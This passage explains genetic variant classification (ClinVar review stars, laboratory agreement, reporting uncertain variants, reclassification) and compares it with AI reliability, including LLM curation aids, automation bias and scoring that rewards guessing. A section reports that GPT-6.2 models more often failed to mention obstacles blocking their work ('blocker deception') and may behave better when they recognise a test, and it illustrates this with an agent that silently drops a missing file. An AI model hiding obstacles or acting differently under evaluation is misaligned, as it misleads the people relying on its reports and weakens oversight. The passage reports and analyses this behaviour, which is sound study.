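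### What ClinVar's stars measure

ClinVar gives each variant between zero and four gold stars to show how much review its classification has had.

| Stars | Review behind the classification |
|---|---|
| 4 | A recognised practice guideline |
| 3 | A ClinGen-approved expert panel |
| 2 | Several submitters who gave their criteria and agree |
| 1 | One such submitter, or several who disagree |
| 0 | No stated criteria, or no classification |

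A panel can give a variant three stars and still call it uncertain, because the stars do not measure the probability that the variant is pathogenic. One star can mean that a single laboratory has classified the variant or that several disagree, so a reader has to check the text beside it. Two stars are also weaker than they look, because two laboratories can earn the second star by agreeing, even if both relied on the same article or neither has shown its evidence. A submitter can provide a contact address in place of the evidence.

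When a laboratory submits a label that conflicts with a panel's and the difference could affect patient care, the panel contacts the laboratory within three months. They exchange evidence, and the panel reviews the variant again. ClinGen curators also look for conflicting or poorly supported entries. When they find one, ClinVar gives the submitter 60 days to update it. If no update arrives, ClinVar flags the entry, which stays visible but no longer counts towards the overall classification. One common reason for flagging an entry is that it is an outlier without sufficient evidence, so a laboratory that disagrees with all the others can keep its entry in the classification by supplying better evidence.

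### How often trained reviewers agree

Soon after the 2015 standards appeared, nine American laboratories tested them on 99 variants. According to *Taming the genome*, all nine laboratories classified nine of the variants, and three randomly chosen laboratories classified each of the other 90. Each laboratory used both its own method and the new standards.

The laboratories agreed on only 34% of the variants, whichever method they used. Adopting the same rules did not help by itself, because the laboratories applied them differently. After they discussed the cases and clarified the criteria, agreement rose to 71%, which still left more than a quarter of the variants in dispute.

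Agreement looks much higher in routine data. *Clinical Laboratories Implement the ACMG AMP Guidelines to Resolve Differences* (Harrison 2016) found that laboratories agreed on 88% of 6,169 variants that at least two of them had submitted to ClinVar, counting "pathogenic" and "likely pathogenic" as the same classification. For another 8%, they disagreed only over whether the variant was uncertain or at least likely benign. The other 4%, or 216 variants, matter most to patients, because one laboratory called the variant pathogenic or likely pathogenic and another did not.

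Some disagreements come from plain mistakes. *Quality assurance for next-generation sequencing diagnostics of rare neurological diseases* describes a European laboratory that reported a single *FIG4* variant as the cause of a patient's illness, although the disease requires two faulty copies of the gene. Training can help. In *An Initial Survey of the Performances of Exome Variant Analysis*, 53 Chinese laboratories received the same patient data, and their results differed widely because many had misused the criteria. The results became more consistent after a training programme.

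### Thirty variants and about 26 opinions on each

The SVC v4.0 pilot, which Biesecker and colleagues presented in March 2026, tested the draft rules under easier conditions. Curators from experienced laboratories classified 30 variants, with an average of 26 classifications per variant. All the curators received the same evidence, so the pilot could not measure disagreements that arise when one laboratory finds an article that another misses.

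On a three-level scale (pathogenic or likely pathogenic, uncertain, and benign or likely benign), agreement was above 90% for 28 of the 30 variants. The table shows some of the easier and harder cases.

| Variant and main evidence | Expected label (points) | Agreement, three levels | Curators who rejected the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missense, strong match with symptoms | Pathogenic (16) | 100% | 0% |
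| In-frame deletion | Likely pathogenic (8) | 92.0% | 24.0% |
| Early stop signal, relevance of the affected segment in doubt | Uncertain (0) | 86.2% | 3.4% |
| In-frame deletion | Likely pathogenic (7) | 61.5% | 11.5% |
| Missense, population data only | Likely benign (−1) | 92.3% | 42.3% |
| Missense, prediction software only | Likely benign (−1) | 100% | 42.3% |

An *in-frame deletion* removes part of a protein but leaves the rest of its sequence intact. The curator has to judge how much the missing part matters to the protein's function, and the draft gave too little guidance on this. For the deletion with the lowest agreement, 16 curators chose "likely pathogenic" and 10 chose "uncertain".

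The last row shows that curators can agree on a classification without all believing it is right. All 26 reached "likely benign" by following the rules, but 11 disagreed with that label when asked. The agreement figure measures how clear the instructions are. A patient would also want to know whether the label is right, which the pilot didn't test.

The 34% from 2015 can't be compared directly with the new figure of over 90%. The 34% is the share of variants on which every laboratory chose the same label, while the new figure is the share of curators who chose the same broad group. In the pilot, every curator chose the same one of the five labels for only 12 of the 30 variants, or 40%. But unanimity is much less likely with 26 people than with a few. If each person has a 95% chance of choosing the usual label, a group of three will all choose it 86% of the time, but a group of 26 will do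 so only 26% of the time. Comparing the two sets of rules fairly would require giving the same variants and evidence to the same number of people.

### Why "a reputable source says so" no longer counts

PP5, the 2015 criterion for variants that a reputable source had already called pathogenic, risked counting the same evidence twice. It applied only when "the evidence is not available to the laboratory" (quoted in Clinical Genomics' *acmg criterias*), so the laboratory could not check whether the source had relied on the same evidence it was using itself.

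Two laboratories could reinforce each other's mistakes. Suppose both know of the same family study and have 5 points for a variant, one short of "likely pathogenic". Laboratory A makes an arithmetic error and submits "likely pathogenic" to ClinVar. Laboratory B counts A's label as 1 point, reaches 6 and submits the same label. ClinVar now gives the classification two stars because two laboratories agree, although the evidence still supports only an 81% probability that the variant is pathogenic.

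In *The ACMG/AMP reputable source criteria for the interpretation of sequence variants*, Biesecker and Harrison (2018) recommended on behalf of a ClinGen working group that laboratories stop using the reputable source criterion. Teaching slides from the Mayo Foundation (2025) list it as discontinued. Laboratories can still use an expert panel's work, because the panel publishes its evidence. When a panel relies on patients from another ClinVar entry, it records that entry's number so that nobody counts the same patients twice.

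### When several AI models agree

A user who is unsure about an AI answer may ask two other models and feel reassured when they agree. But models often give their conclusions without the evidence for them. Developers also train their models on much of the same public text, so an error that is common online can appear in all three answers.

When prediction programs share data, the criteria that Clinical Genomics lists already limit a laboratory to counting their combined result once.

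Suppose three models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely. If their errors were independent, an answer all three agreed on would have a 98.5% probability of being right. If they always made the same errors, the probability would still be 80%. An evaluator can estimate the actual probability by testing the models on the same questions. If all three agreed on 760 of 1,000 test questions and were right on 700 of those, their shared answers would be right about 92% of the time on questions of that kind. Without such a test, the cautious choice is to count the three answers as one, as one would with matching claims from web pages of unknown origin.

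Disagreement between models can be more useful than agreement because it helps a reviewer find the answers that need checking. The reviewer can then compare the evidence behind those answers, as ClinGen's panels do. A majority vote would favor any error that most of the models share.

### Language models as curators' assistants

Curators spend much of their time finding articles and checking whether they describe the right variant. Saadat and Fellay (2026), in *Large Language Models for Variant-Centric Functional Evidence Mining*, tested two OpenAI models on this work, using articles that ClinGen's curators had already assessed. The models had to find laboratory experiments on a particular variant and classify the results as showing damage or normal function.

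The stronger model, o4-mini, was 96% accurate, but only on the cases it decided. Of 466 article-variant pairs, it matched the variant to the article in 323 and gave a verdict on about 296. About 285 of those verdicts were right, or 61% of all the pairs. Declining to answer was often sensible, since crediting an experiment to the wrong variant could mislead a patient, but it left the curator to assess more than a third of the pairs.

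The test set also made high accuracy easy. The published rates imply that about 267 of the 296 experiments showed damage, so a program that always answered "damage" would have scored 90%. The model's specificity of 0.83 is more informative. The model recognised about 24 of the 29 normal results and called the other five damaging. With a strong assay, that mistake turns −4 points into +4. The weaker model, gpt-4o-mini, made the same mistake on about 22 of 35 normal results.

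Both models chose the correct evidence strength from four options only about a third of the time, partly because the details that show whether an assay is reliable are often in figures or supplementary files. These are older, small models, and current ones may do better.

*OtoVCE* (Ye, Wang and Chen, 2026) describes a system for inherited hearing loss that feeds a language model's judgements into the points framework. A conventional program first applies ClinGen's hearing-loss rules, with some additions. If the variant is still uncertain, the language model reads the relevant articles and grades the evidence about patients and experiments. A fixed formula then combines all the evidence, starting from a 10% prior, so the language model never chooses the label itself.

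The language model added only a little. Adding it to the rules raised the AUROC from 0.965 to 0.976. At a cut-off that falsely flagged 1% of benign variants, the system caught 72.5% of pathogenic ones, 5.5 percentage points more than without the model. The model's grades also depended heavily on the prompt. When the prompt included the variant's predicted disease mechanism, the grades separated pathogenic from benign variants with an AUROC of 0.72. Without that information, the AUROC on the same articles was 0.54, little better than chance.

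Ye and colleagues could compare the system with ClinGen's expert panel on only 50 variants. Agreement was moderate, with a *kappa* of 0.57 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The system and the panel never disagreed so far that one called a variant harmful and the other called it benign. In a separate check against ClinVar, the system wrongly called three variants harmful after all the prediction software had classified them as harmful.

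They also confirmed that all 3,185 article numbers the model cited belonged to real articles, but a curator still has to check that each article supports the claim it is cited for.

In both systems, the human curator still has to confirm that an article concerns the right variant, decide how far to trust the assay, and check whether the same patients have already been counted. The curator can also overrule the calculated label. Experts disagree on these decisions, so having a model read the articles doesn't remove the hardest part of the job.

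### Does a human signature amount to oversight?

Expert sign-off is a safeguard only if the reviewer would notice a mistake. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it properly. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested for it by having 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system (*Radiology*, 2023). The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

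Variant curators may do better, because they have more time and can open the cited article. The SVC v4.0 pilot gives some reason for hope. The rules led all 26 curators to the same label, but 11 objected to it. They did so because the organisers asked for their opinions separately, and the final labels alone would not have shown the disagreement.

The design of a review system can affect how likely reviewers are to object. In ClinGen's software, a curator has to write an extra explanation to reject the calculated label but not to accept it. The explanation helps later readers, but having to write it may discourage a tired curator from objecting. Fast drafting adds to the pressure to accept. OtoVCE's language model takes 2.4 seconds per variant, so it could produce drafts far faster than anyone could check them.

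Omissions are harder to catch than errors, because a reviewer can check the articles in a summary but not the ones a model left out. When o4-mini screened abstracts for relevant experiments, it missed about 12% of them. A curator who read only the articles it selected would not know the others existed. Reviewers could estimate how much the model was missing by searching the literature themselves for a sample of variants.

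The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The Act originally set a start date of August 2026 for most high-risk uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

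Article 14 does not specify how many errors a reviewer must catch. A laboratory or an AI developer could check its reviewers by mixing some deliberately wrong suggestions into test cases, as the mammography experiment did, and counting how many they reject. If the reviewers approve most of the wrong suggestions, their review adds little protection, however well qualified they are.

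## Deciding which uncertain results to report, and in what words

A laboratory that has classified a variant as being of uncertain significance (a VUS) still has to decide whether to tell the patient. ACMG's 2026 statement, by Mighton and colleagues, gives voluntary advice on this. Its main recommendation is to report a VUS if symptoms prompted the test and the gene fits them, and generally to leave it out if the person is healthy.

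### Why the reason for the test matters

The same evidence gives a variant a higher probability of being pathogenic in someone who is ill than in a healthy person, because the prior is higher. The VUS that may well explain the invented heart patient's illness could also be found in a screening test of a healthy person, who has no illness for it to explain.

Evidence is also easier to gather when the patient is ill, because a clinician can check whether sick relatives share the variant. Many disease-causing variants occur in only one family. If the laboratory doesn't report such a variant the first time it appears, nobody may ever collect the evidence to settle whether it causes disease.

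| Situation | ACMG's advice on a VUS |
|---|---|
| Symptoms, and the gene fits them | Report it |
| Symptoms, but the gene fits them poorly | Leave it out of an exome or genome report, or play it down |
| Symptoms, one VUS in a gene for a recessive disease, no variant found in the other copy | May leave it out or list it separately, unless the gene is a very strong match |
| Healthy, but with a family history that points to the gene | Consider reporting it |
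| Healthy, screening test | Do not report it |
| Healthy, and a partner has a pathogenic variant in the same gene | May report a VUS-high, with consent |

The restrictions on testing people with symptoms matter because panels have grown. *Rates and Classification of Variants of Uncertain Significance* (Chen, Facio and colleagues, 2023) analysed results from 1.69 million people tested by one commercial laboratory, mostly with multigene panels. Of these people, 41% had at least one VUS and 31.7% had only VUSs. Mighton and colleagues cite a somewhat lower VUS rate, a third of panel reports. The share of people with only uncertain results rose with the number of genes tested, while the share with a diagnosis stayed below 20%.

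The rule for recessive diseases could shorten many reports. In the same data, 41.5% of uncertain variants were in genes linked only to recessive disease, and about 95% of people with such a variant had no second uncertain or disease-causing variant in the same gene.

A laboratory can only judge whether a gene fits a patient's symptoms if the clinician describes them. Without a description, the laboratory may have to report more uncertain variants to avoid missing the relevant one.

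### When a healthy person gets one anyway

Couples are an exception because the stakes are higher when one partner has a VUS and the other carries a pathogenic variant for a recessive disease in the same gene. Mighton and colleagues acknowledge that the carrier's variant doesn't make the VUS any more likely to be pathogenic. But if the VUS has a 50% chance of being pathogenic, each child has a ¼ × ½ chance, or 12.5%, of inheriting two faulty copies. The couple can also act on the result, for example by having further tests during pregnancy, and few couples will have results in the same gene.

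If both partners have only a VUS in the gene, and each variant has a 50% chance of being pathogenic, each child has about a 6% chance of having the condition. ACMG does not recommend reporting the variants in that case until researchers have studied the outcomes.

Other exceptions also depend on whether someone can act on the result. A laboratory may report a VUS-high in a newborn whose other copy of the gene has a pathogenic variant, if a clinical or biochemical test can confirm the disease. It may consider reporting one that could cause a severe drug reaction, or one found in population screening for a highly treatable condition. In all these cases, Mighton and colleagues want the person to have education beforehand, explicit consent and genetic counselling.

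### Subclasses, supplements and the next test

Mighton and colleagues strongly recommend printing the VUS subclass on the report and explaining what it means. A clinician with time to follow up only one variant can then choose a VUS-high, which is more likely than the lower subclasses to be reclassified as likely pathogenic.

A laboratory can move VUS-low variants to a supplement that lists each variant's full name, gene, disease and pattern of inheritance, or it can leave them out altogether. ACMG considers leaving them out most suitable where a test is unlikely to find the cause and follow-up is unlikely to produce more evidence, as in most testing for inherited cancer. One laboratory already omits VUS-low variants from its cancer panel reports, and another reports only VUS-high variants in a population screening study.

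Even if the laboratory leaves a variant off the report, it should submit the variant and its evidence to ClinVar, because the next laboratory to find the variant may have a patient whose symptoms fit.

The report should also name the test that could settle the classification. For the heart patient, a useful sentence would be: "We recommend testing both parents, because we would reclassify this variant as likely pathogenic if neither parent carried it." Other variants call for different tests, such as an enzyme measurement or an RNA analysis to look for disrupted splicing. ACMG encourages laboratories to ask clinicians to share the results.

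### Treating a VUS as a diagnosis, or as nothing

Clinicians can misread an uncertain result in two ways. Mighton and colleagues warn that clinicians may take a VUS for the cause of an illness and provide inappropriate care, or may dismiss it as irrelevant. They don't estimate how often either happens, so it is hard to say which error deserves more weight.

Suppose the heart patient's clinician treats her VUS as the diagnosis and tests her two children for it. One child doesn't carry it, so the family stops that child's heart checks. If the variant later proves benign, the child may have inherited the real cause and gone years without a check. Now suppose the clinician treats the VUS as a negative result. Nobody tests the parents, so the variant stays uncertain, even though those two tests would have provided enough evidence to reclassify it as likely pathogenic. As a result, the children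 miss out on a useful test.

Subclasses should help with the second mistake but could encourage the first. A VUS-high variant with 5 points has an 81% probability of being pathogenic at the standard prior, so a clinician who treats these variants as diagnoses will be wrong about one time in five.

An uncertain result can do harm even when nobody misreads it. Chen and colleagues note that some patients quickly dismiss a variant of uncertain significance, while others feel anxious about it for a long time.

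### What patients asked for

Mighton and colleagues surveyed 828 people in 43 countries about the proposed rules between June and November 2024. Most agreed with almost all of them. The exception was a proposal about chromosomal microarray tests done after birth, which look for missing or extra stretches of DNA. Under this proposal, labs would not report uncertain findings unrelated to the patient's symptoms or family history. Only 46.2% supported it, and 33.5% opposed it.

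Patients and their representatives generally wanted laboratories to report uncertain results in more situations than clinicians or laboratory staff did. But only 36 of them responded, and they came through advocacy organisations, so they may be more interested in genetic detail than most patients. Clinicians and laboratory staff, who have to explain and follow up each VUS, made up 89% of the respondents. The survey is therefore better evidence of what professionals find workable than of what patients want.

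Respondents mostly opposed letting people opt out of uncertain results. ACMG would let patients choose in rare cases, including choosing to receive a VUS from a screening test, if the laboratory can customise reports and the patient gets extensive counselling first.

### Ancestry and unequal uncertainty

Reporting rules affect some groups more than others because some groups have more uncertain results. In Chen and colleagues' data, Pacific Islanders had one VUS for every 46 genes tested, the highest rate of any group, and Ashkenazi Jews had one for every 71, the lowest. At those rates, an 80-gene panel would find an average of 1.7 VUSs per Pacific Islander and 1.1 per Ashkenazi Jew.

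Laboratories might also resolve these variants at different rates across racial groups. Pleasant, Boggan and colleagues (2025) looked for such a difference in 932 people who had a VUS in a breast-cancer gene (*Reclassification of variants of uncertain significance by race, ethnicity, and ancestry*). Laboratories had reclassified 19% of the variants in White participants, 23% in Black participants and 27% in Asian participants. The differences were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.25), and 92% of all reclassified variants moved towards benign.

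This is mildly reassuring, but the study was too small to show that the rates are equal. The Asian participants had only 56 uncertain variants. The odds that these would be reclassified were 1.68 times those for White participants' variants, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.88 to 3.20, so the true odds could be slightly lower or about three times as high.

Resolving uncertain variants at equal rates wouldn't close the gap between groups. If one group starts with 150 uncertain variants and another with 100, and laboratories resolve 20% of each, the groups still have 120 and 80. Asian and Black participants were also more likely to have more than one uncertain variant (14.6% of each group, compared with 8.4% of White participants).

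Mighton and colleagues expect subclasses to help under-represented groups by drawing attention to VUS-high variants and away from the many that are probably harmless. But the subclasses reflect the evidence collected so far, so a harmful variant in a little-studied population may be classed as VUS-low only because nobody has described other patients who carry it. A laboratory that leaves VUS-low variants out of its reports would not report that variant.

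### Exams that reward a guess

Geneticists have a standard label for "we don't know" and argue about when to report it. Developers of language models have mostly used tests that discourage that answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that such tests help explain why models keep producing *hallucinations*, plausible but false statements.

Most tests are flawed in the same way as training that rewards only right answers, because they never score a guess lower than "I don't know". Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to select and adjust their models, so a model that guesses when uncertain looks better to them than an equally capable one that answers "I don't know".

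Kalai and colleagues also explain why a model has so many gaps to fill by guessing. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one missing from its training text. The share of such facts that appear exactly once in the text is a good estimate of how much the text leaves out, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least about 20% wrong after its first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text.

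The argument explains an incentive but doesn't show how much that incentive contributes to hallucination in current models. Developers also use training methods to reduce hallucinations, and the same paper cites evidence that several of them work.

### The price of a wrong answer

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model what a mistake will cost. The question states a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

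*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

The right-hand side is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so answering raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above the threshold. At *t* = 0.9 the penalty is 0.9/0.1, or 9 points. A model that is 95% likely to be right gains 0.95 and loses 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 on average, so its expected score is 0.50. At 80% it gains 0.80 and loses 1.80, so it should answer "I don't know".

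| Chance of being right | *t* = 0 (no penalty) | *t* = 0.5 (penalty 1) | *t* = 0.75 (penalty 3) | *t* = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |

Under the same formula, the geneticists' 90% certainty threshold for "likely pathogenic" amounts to treating a false label as nine times as bad as a true one is good, compared with leaving the variant uncertain. The 95% threshold from 2008 implies a ratio of 19. The committees did not choose their thresholds this way, but the ratio is a useful check on whether a threshold suits the harm a mistake could do.

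### Four models that should have said less

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a follow-up in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how scoring affects the case for a simple safeguard. The model answers a question twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and declines to answer if they don't. They tried this with four models on 4,326 factual questions, without telling the models how the answers would be scored. The percentages of wrong answers below are derived from the published scores.

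| Model | Right answers, without → with safeguard | Wrong answers, without → with safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

With the safeguard, GPT-5 gave right answers 7 percentage points less often and wrong answers 30 points less often. Most users would welcome that trade, but all four models would drop on a leaderboard that counts only right answers. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty tested for wrong answers. When there was no penalty, the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of declining.

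The models adjusted when told the penalty for a mistake, but not enough. With a penalty of 1 point, GPT-5's score without the safeguard rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question mentioned the penalty. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so a program that answered "I don't know" to everything would have beaten them. Newer, stronger models may do better.

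Models also differ in how often they decline to answer. Kumaran and colleagues gave five models the option of not answering and advised them that it was "better to be safe than sorry". A 70-billion-parameter Llama model declined only 4% of the time, so the researchers left it out of the analysis. They also told the other four to decline when their confidence was below a stated level, varied that level, and concluded that the models used their internal confidence to follow the instruction.

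Users rarely state a threshold outside a test, as Kalai and colleagues concede. ACMG sets its reporting rule by type of genetic test, so it doesn't rely on each patient to choose. A developer could similarly set a high default threshold for drug doses and a low one for film suggestions.

### How people read a model's doubts

A model that answers can still express doubt in its wording, but this helps only if readers notice. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people a model's answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to match the model's internal confidence,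 people estimated accuracy better and were more able to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The exact wording may matter too. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the system's answers included first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers themselves. "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. One possible reason is that people could take the impersonal phrase to mean that experts disagree, rather than that this particular answer may be wrong.

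Both experiments support wording that varies with the model's confidence. A standard warning under every answer doesn't help readers choose which answers to check.

### Training a model to mark its doubts

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write an "uncertain" marker at any reasoning step where it was uncertain of a fact. Another program can then search for evidence before the model gives its answer. They also trained a model to give a confidence level at the end, using a reward equivalent to the one from Damani and colleagues, but a final percentage can't show which step was uncertain.

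The reward was 5 points for a right answer without a marker, 3.5 for a right answer with one, 0 for a wrong answer with one and −2 for a wrong answer without one. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected reward is 7*p* − 2 without the marker and 3.5*p* with it, so adding the marker gives a higher expected reward when *p* is below about 57%. A developer who wanted this warning on answers that are 80% likely to be right would need a larger penalty for unmarked wrong answers.

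On one test set, factual errors with no marker fell from 48.5% to 4.3% of all wrong answers. The average result over six datasets was weaker. The marker accompanied 58.7% of wrong answers, up from 38.0%, so about two in five still had no marker. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but part of that gain may come from better formatting, because the original model gave a final answer in the required form only 59% of the time and the trained model almost always did.

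The trained model marked answers selectively. In one version, a second program read the model's internal activity to decide when to search for evidence, and about 83% of the answers that triggered a search were wrong. These results show that software can use the marker, but the study did not test whether people would read it correctly.

### Obstacles left out of the report

An AI system can also leave out something it has already found. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced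 these omissions.

Suppose a manager asks an AI agent to add up a year's sales from twelve monthly files. The October file is missing, so the agent adds up the other eleven and reports the result as the annual total, even though the manager could have supplied the file in a minute. Better calibration would not necessarily prevent this, since the agent may be quite sure that the October file is missing and still not mention it.

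Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, is wary of being reassured by the similar scores on the other tests, and expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve. The system card also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If models behave better during tests, omissions could be more common in ordinary work than in the tests.

### Two reporting rules for an AI system

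In essence, ACMG advises reporting uncertainty when someone can act on it and saying what would resolve it. The missing sales file meets both conditions. Similarly, OpenAI says that when GPT-6 Astra needs information, it asks a question "when the answer could change the outcome" and waits for a reply before consequential decisions. OpenAI is describing its own product, but the standard is sensible for deciding what to report as well as what to ask.

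For the question about a medicine and grapefruit juice, "consult a professional" is a weak warning because it would fit almost any medical question. The system could instead answer, "Probably yes, but I could not confirm it for your brand. You can find this in the interactions section of the leaflet." The user then knows what is uncertain and where to check. If the user had asked only about the medicine's history, the system could leave out grapefruit juice.

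A laboratory that omits a variant of uncertain significance from a report makes no claim about that variant, but an AI system that omits a doubt usually keeps the claim, which then looks certain. If a doubt isn't worth the reader's time, the system should consider dropping the claim as well.

It could still keep both in its evidence record, as laboratories do when they submit unreported variants to ClinVar.

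## Revising a classification when the evidence changes

A laboratory classifies a variant using the evidence and rules it has at the time. If another family with the variant comes forward, or geneticists decide to give one kind of evidence less weight, the classification may no longer be right. Somebody then has to notice, return to the evidence record and classify the variant again.

### What prompts a review

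Geneticists don't look at most old classifications again until an event prompts them to. *EMQN best practice guidelines for genetic testing*, European guidance on breast and ovarian cancer, lists four such events: the laboratory finds the variant in another patient; new information comes from another laboratory, an article or a database; somebody reports new symptoms in the patient or a relative; or the patient's consultant asks for a review, perhaps before surgery to reduce the risk of cancer. The laboratory must consider a review if any of these happens after a waiting period it sets, such as 12 months.

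Dutch laboratory geneticists described much the same practice in a focus group for *Reinterpretation, reclassification, and its downstream effects*. They mostly reviewed a variant when someone asked or when it turned up in a new patient, and no Dutch laboratory routinely checked previously classified variants against the latest evidence. Some laboratories do more. The one that supplied Chen and colleagues with data on 1.69 million people monitored new articles, collected information on further patients with the same variants, and tracked how other laboratories classified those variants.

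There is no agreed interval for reviews. *Genetic testing and counseling for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy* says that a review every one to three years is commonly suggested. It also recommends reviewing any variant that a laboratory classified before the 2015 standards, so a change in the rules is itself a reason for review. ACMG recommends that laboratories have a policy on reviews and answer requests promptly, but *Ethical, legal, and policy dimensions and contentions for reanalysis and reinterpretation* reports that professional societies still disagree about who is responsible.

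Waiting for a trigger saves work, but a variant as rare as the heart patient's may never be reviewed unless her clinician asks. *Genetic Testing in Inherited Retinal Disease* advises clinicians that laboratories are receptive to requests that include new family or assay data.

### New evidence, or a new reading of old evidence

A label can change because someone has learned more about the variant, or because the rules now weigh the same evidence differently. *Reassessment of FBN1 variants of uncertain significance using updated ClinGen guidance* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the rules can matter. The study reviewed 72 VUSs in *FBN1*, the gene behind Marfan syndrome, a connective-tissue disorder that can cause the aorta to tear. Under ClinGen's rules for the gene, 29 of the 72 (40.3%) became pathogenic or likely pathogenic. Adding newer ClinGen guidance on symptoms and family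 evidence raised the number to 45 (62.5%).

Symptoms that point to a single gene used to count for 1 point. But about 91% of patients who meet the standard diagnostic criteria for Marfan syndrome have a disease-causing *FBN1* variant. Starting from a 10% prior probability that a variant is pathogenic, it takes about 6 points to reach 91%. The guidance caps the score for symptoms at 5, so symptoms alone can't make a variant likely pathogenic.

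A 23-year-old woman's variant had 3 points under the older rules: one for rarity, one for being a missense variant in a gene where such variants often cause disease, and one for her symptoms. The new guidance raised the total to 7 using the same three pieces of evidence, and the stated probability went from 50% to 95%.

There was good reason for that change, since geneticists had worked out what a diagnosis of Marfan syndrome implies about the gene. But that knowledge concerned Marfan patients in general, not this woman's variant. Some of the other changes were not due to rules alone. For five of the last 16 variants to move up, the symptom evidence came from patients in published articles.

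An amended report should state whether the rules or the evidence changed, and the laboratory can only do that if its record includes the date and version of the rules. The workload also differs, because a program can recalculate every stored classification that used a changed criterion, whereas a person usually has to find and judge new evidence first.

### How often labels change, and in which direction

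Most VUSs keep their label for years. The table compares a commercial laboratory that tested 1.45 million people for hereditary cancer risk between 2006 and 2016, the laboratory in Chen and colleagues' study, and four American cancer centres from *A multicenter study of clinical impact of variant of uncertain significance reclassification* (Makhnoon, Levin and colleagues, 2022).

| | VUSs reclassified | Towards benign | Towards pathogenic |
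|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer tests at one laboratory | 2,048 of 26,670 (7.7%) | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | 37,699 of 512,983 (7.3%) | 80.2% | 19.8% |
| Makhnoon and colleagues | 240 of 3,261 (7.4%) | 88.7% | 11.3% |

The 7.7% in the top row is the share of distinct variants reclassified, with each variant counted once however many people carry it. Of all the VUS it reported, including repeats, the laboratory reclassified 24.9% (46,890 of 184,327). Each reclassified variant had appeared in about 23 reports on average, compared with fewer than six for the others. A patient's VUS is therefore much more likely to be reclassified if other people have the same variant.

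Settled classifications changed far less often. The same laboratory moved only 0.7% of its pathogenic and likely pathogenic variants to a different clinical category, and 0.2% of its benign and likely benign variants.

Typically, about 75% to 95% of reclassified VUSs move towards benign. Most rare variants are harmless, and more evidence tends to show that. The points scale also contributes, because it requires much less evidence for "likely benign" than for "likely pathogenic". Laboratories reclassify the variants they can find evidence about, which are not a random sample, so the same range may not apply to the share of remaining VUSs that are harmless.

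The direction of reclassification can also depend on the gene and the patients. *How does re-classification of variants of unknown significance (VUS) impact the management* reports that 13 VUSs in *BRCA1* and *BRCA2* moved up and 8 moved down among breast and ovarian cancer patients. Another five variants went from likely benign back to uncertain after people who had served as healthy controls developed cancer.

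Upgrades are less common but can have large consequences. Of the 27 upgrades Makhnoon and colleagues found, 12 led to a change in care, such as breast MRI scans or preventive surgery. Several of the other patients had already had the relevant surgery.

Chen and colleagues also examined which evidence resolved the uncertainty. Laboratory experiments appeared 12 times as often in the records of upgraded variants as in those of variants that stayed uncertain, and proof that a variant was new in the patient appeared more than 1,000 times as often. Testing both parents, as the heart patient's report recommends, is therefore one of the best ways to get a VUS upgraded.

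The time a change will take is hard to predict. At the cancer-testing laboratory, the median was 1.17 years for downgrades and 1.86 years for upgrades. Chen and colleagues found that downgrades took longer, with a mean of 30.7 months compared with 22.4 months for upgrades. A new label can also change again. In *The effects of genomic germline variant reclassification on clinical cancer care*, 51 of the 315 reclassified variants changed more than once.

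### Recomputing the label from the record

Suppose ClinGen tells laboratories to give less weight to a variant's absence from population databases. Absence was worth 2 points in the 2015 standards and is worth 1 in the *FBN1* rules that Shin and colleagues used. A laboratory has two likely pathogenic variants on file, and both records include this criterion.

| Evidence | Variant A, old → new | Variant B, old → new |
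|---|---|---|
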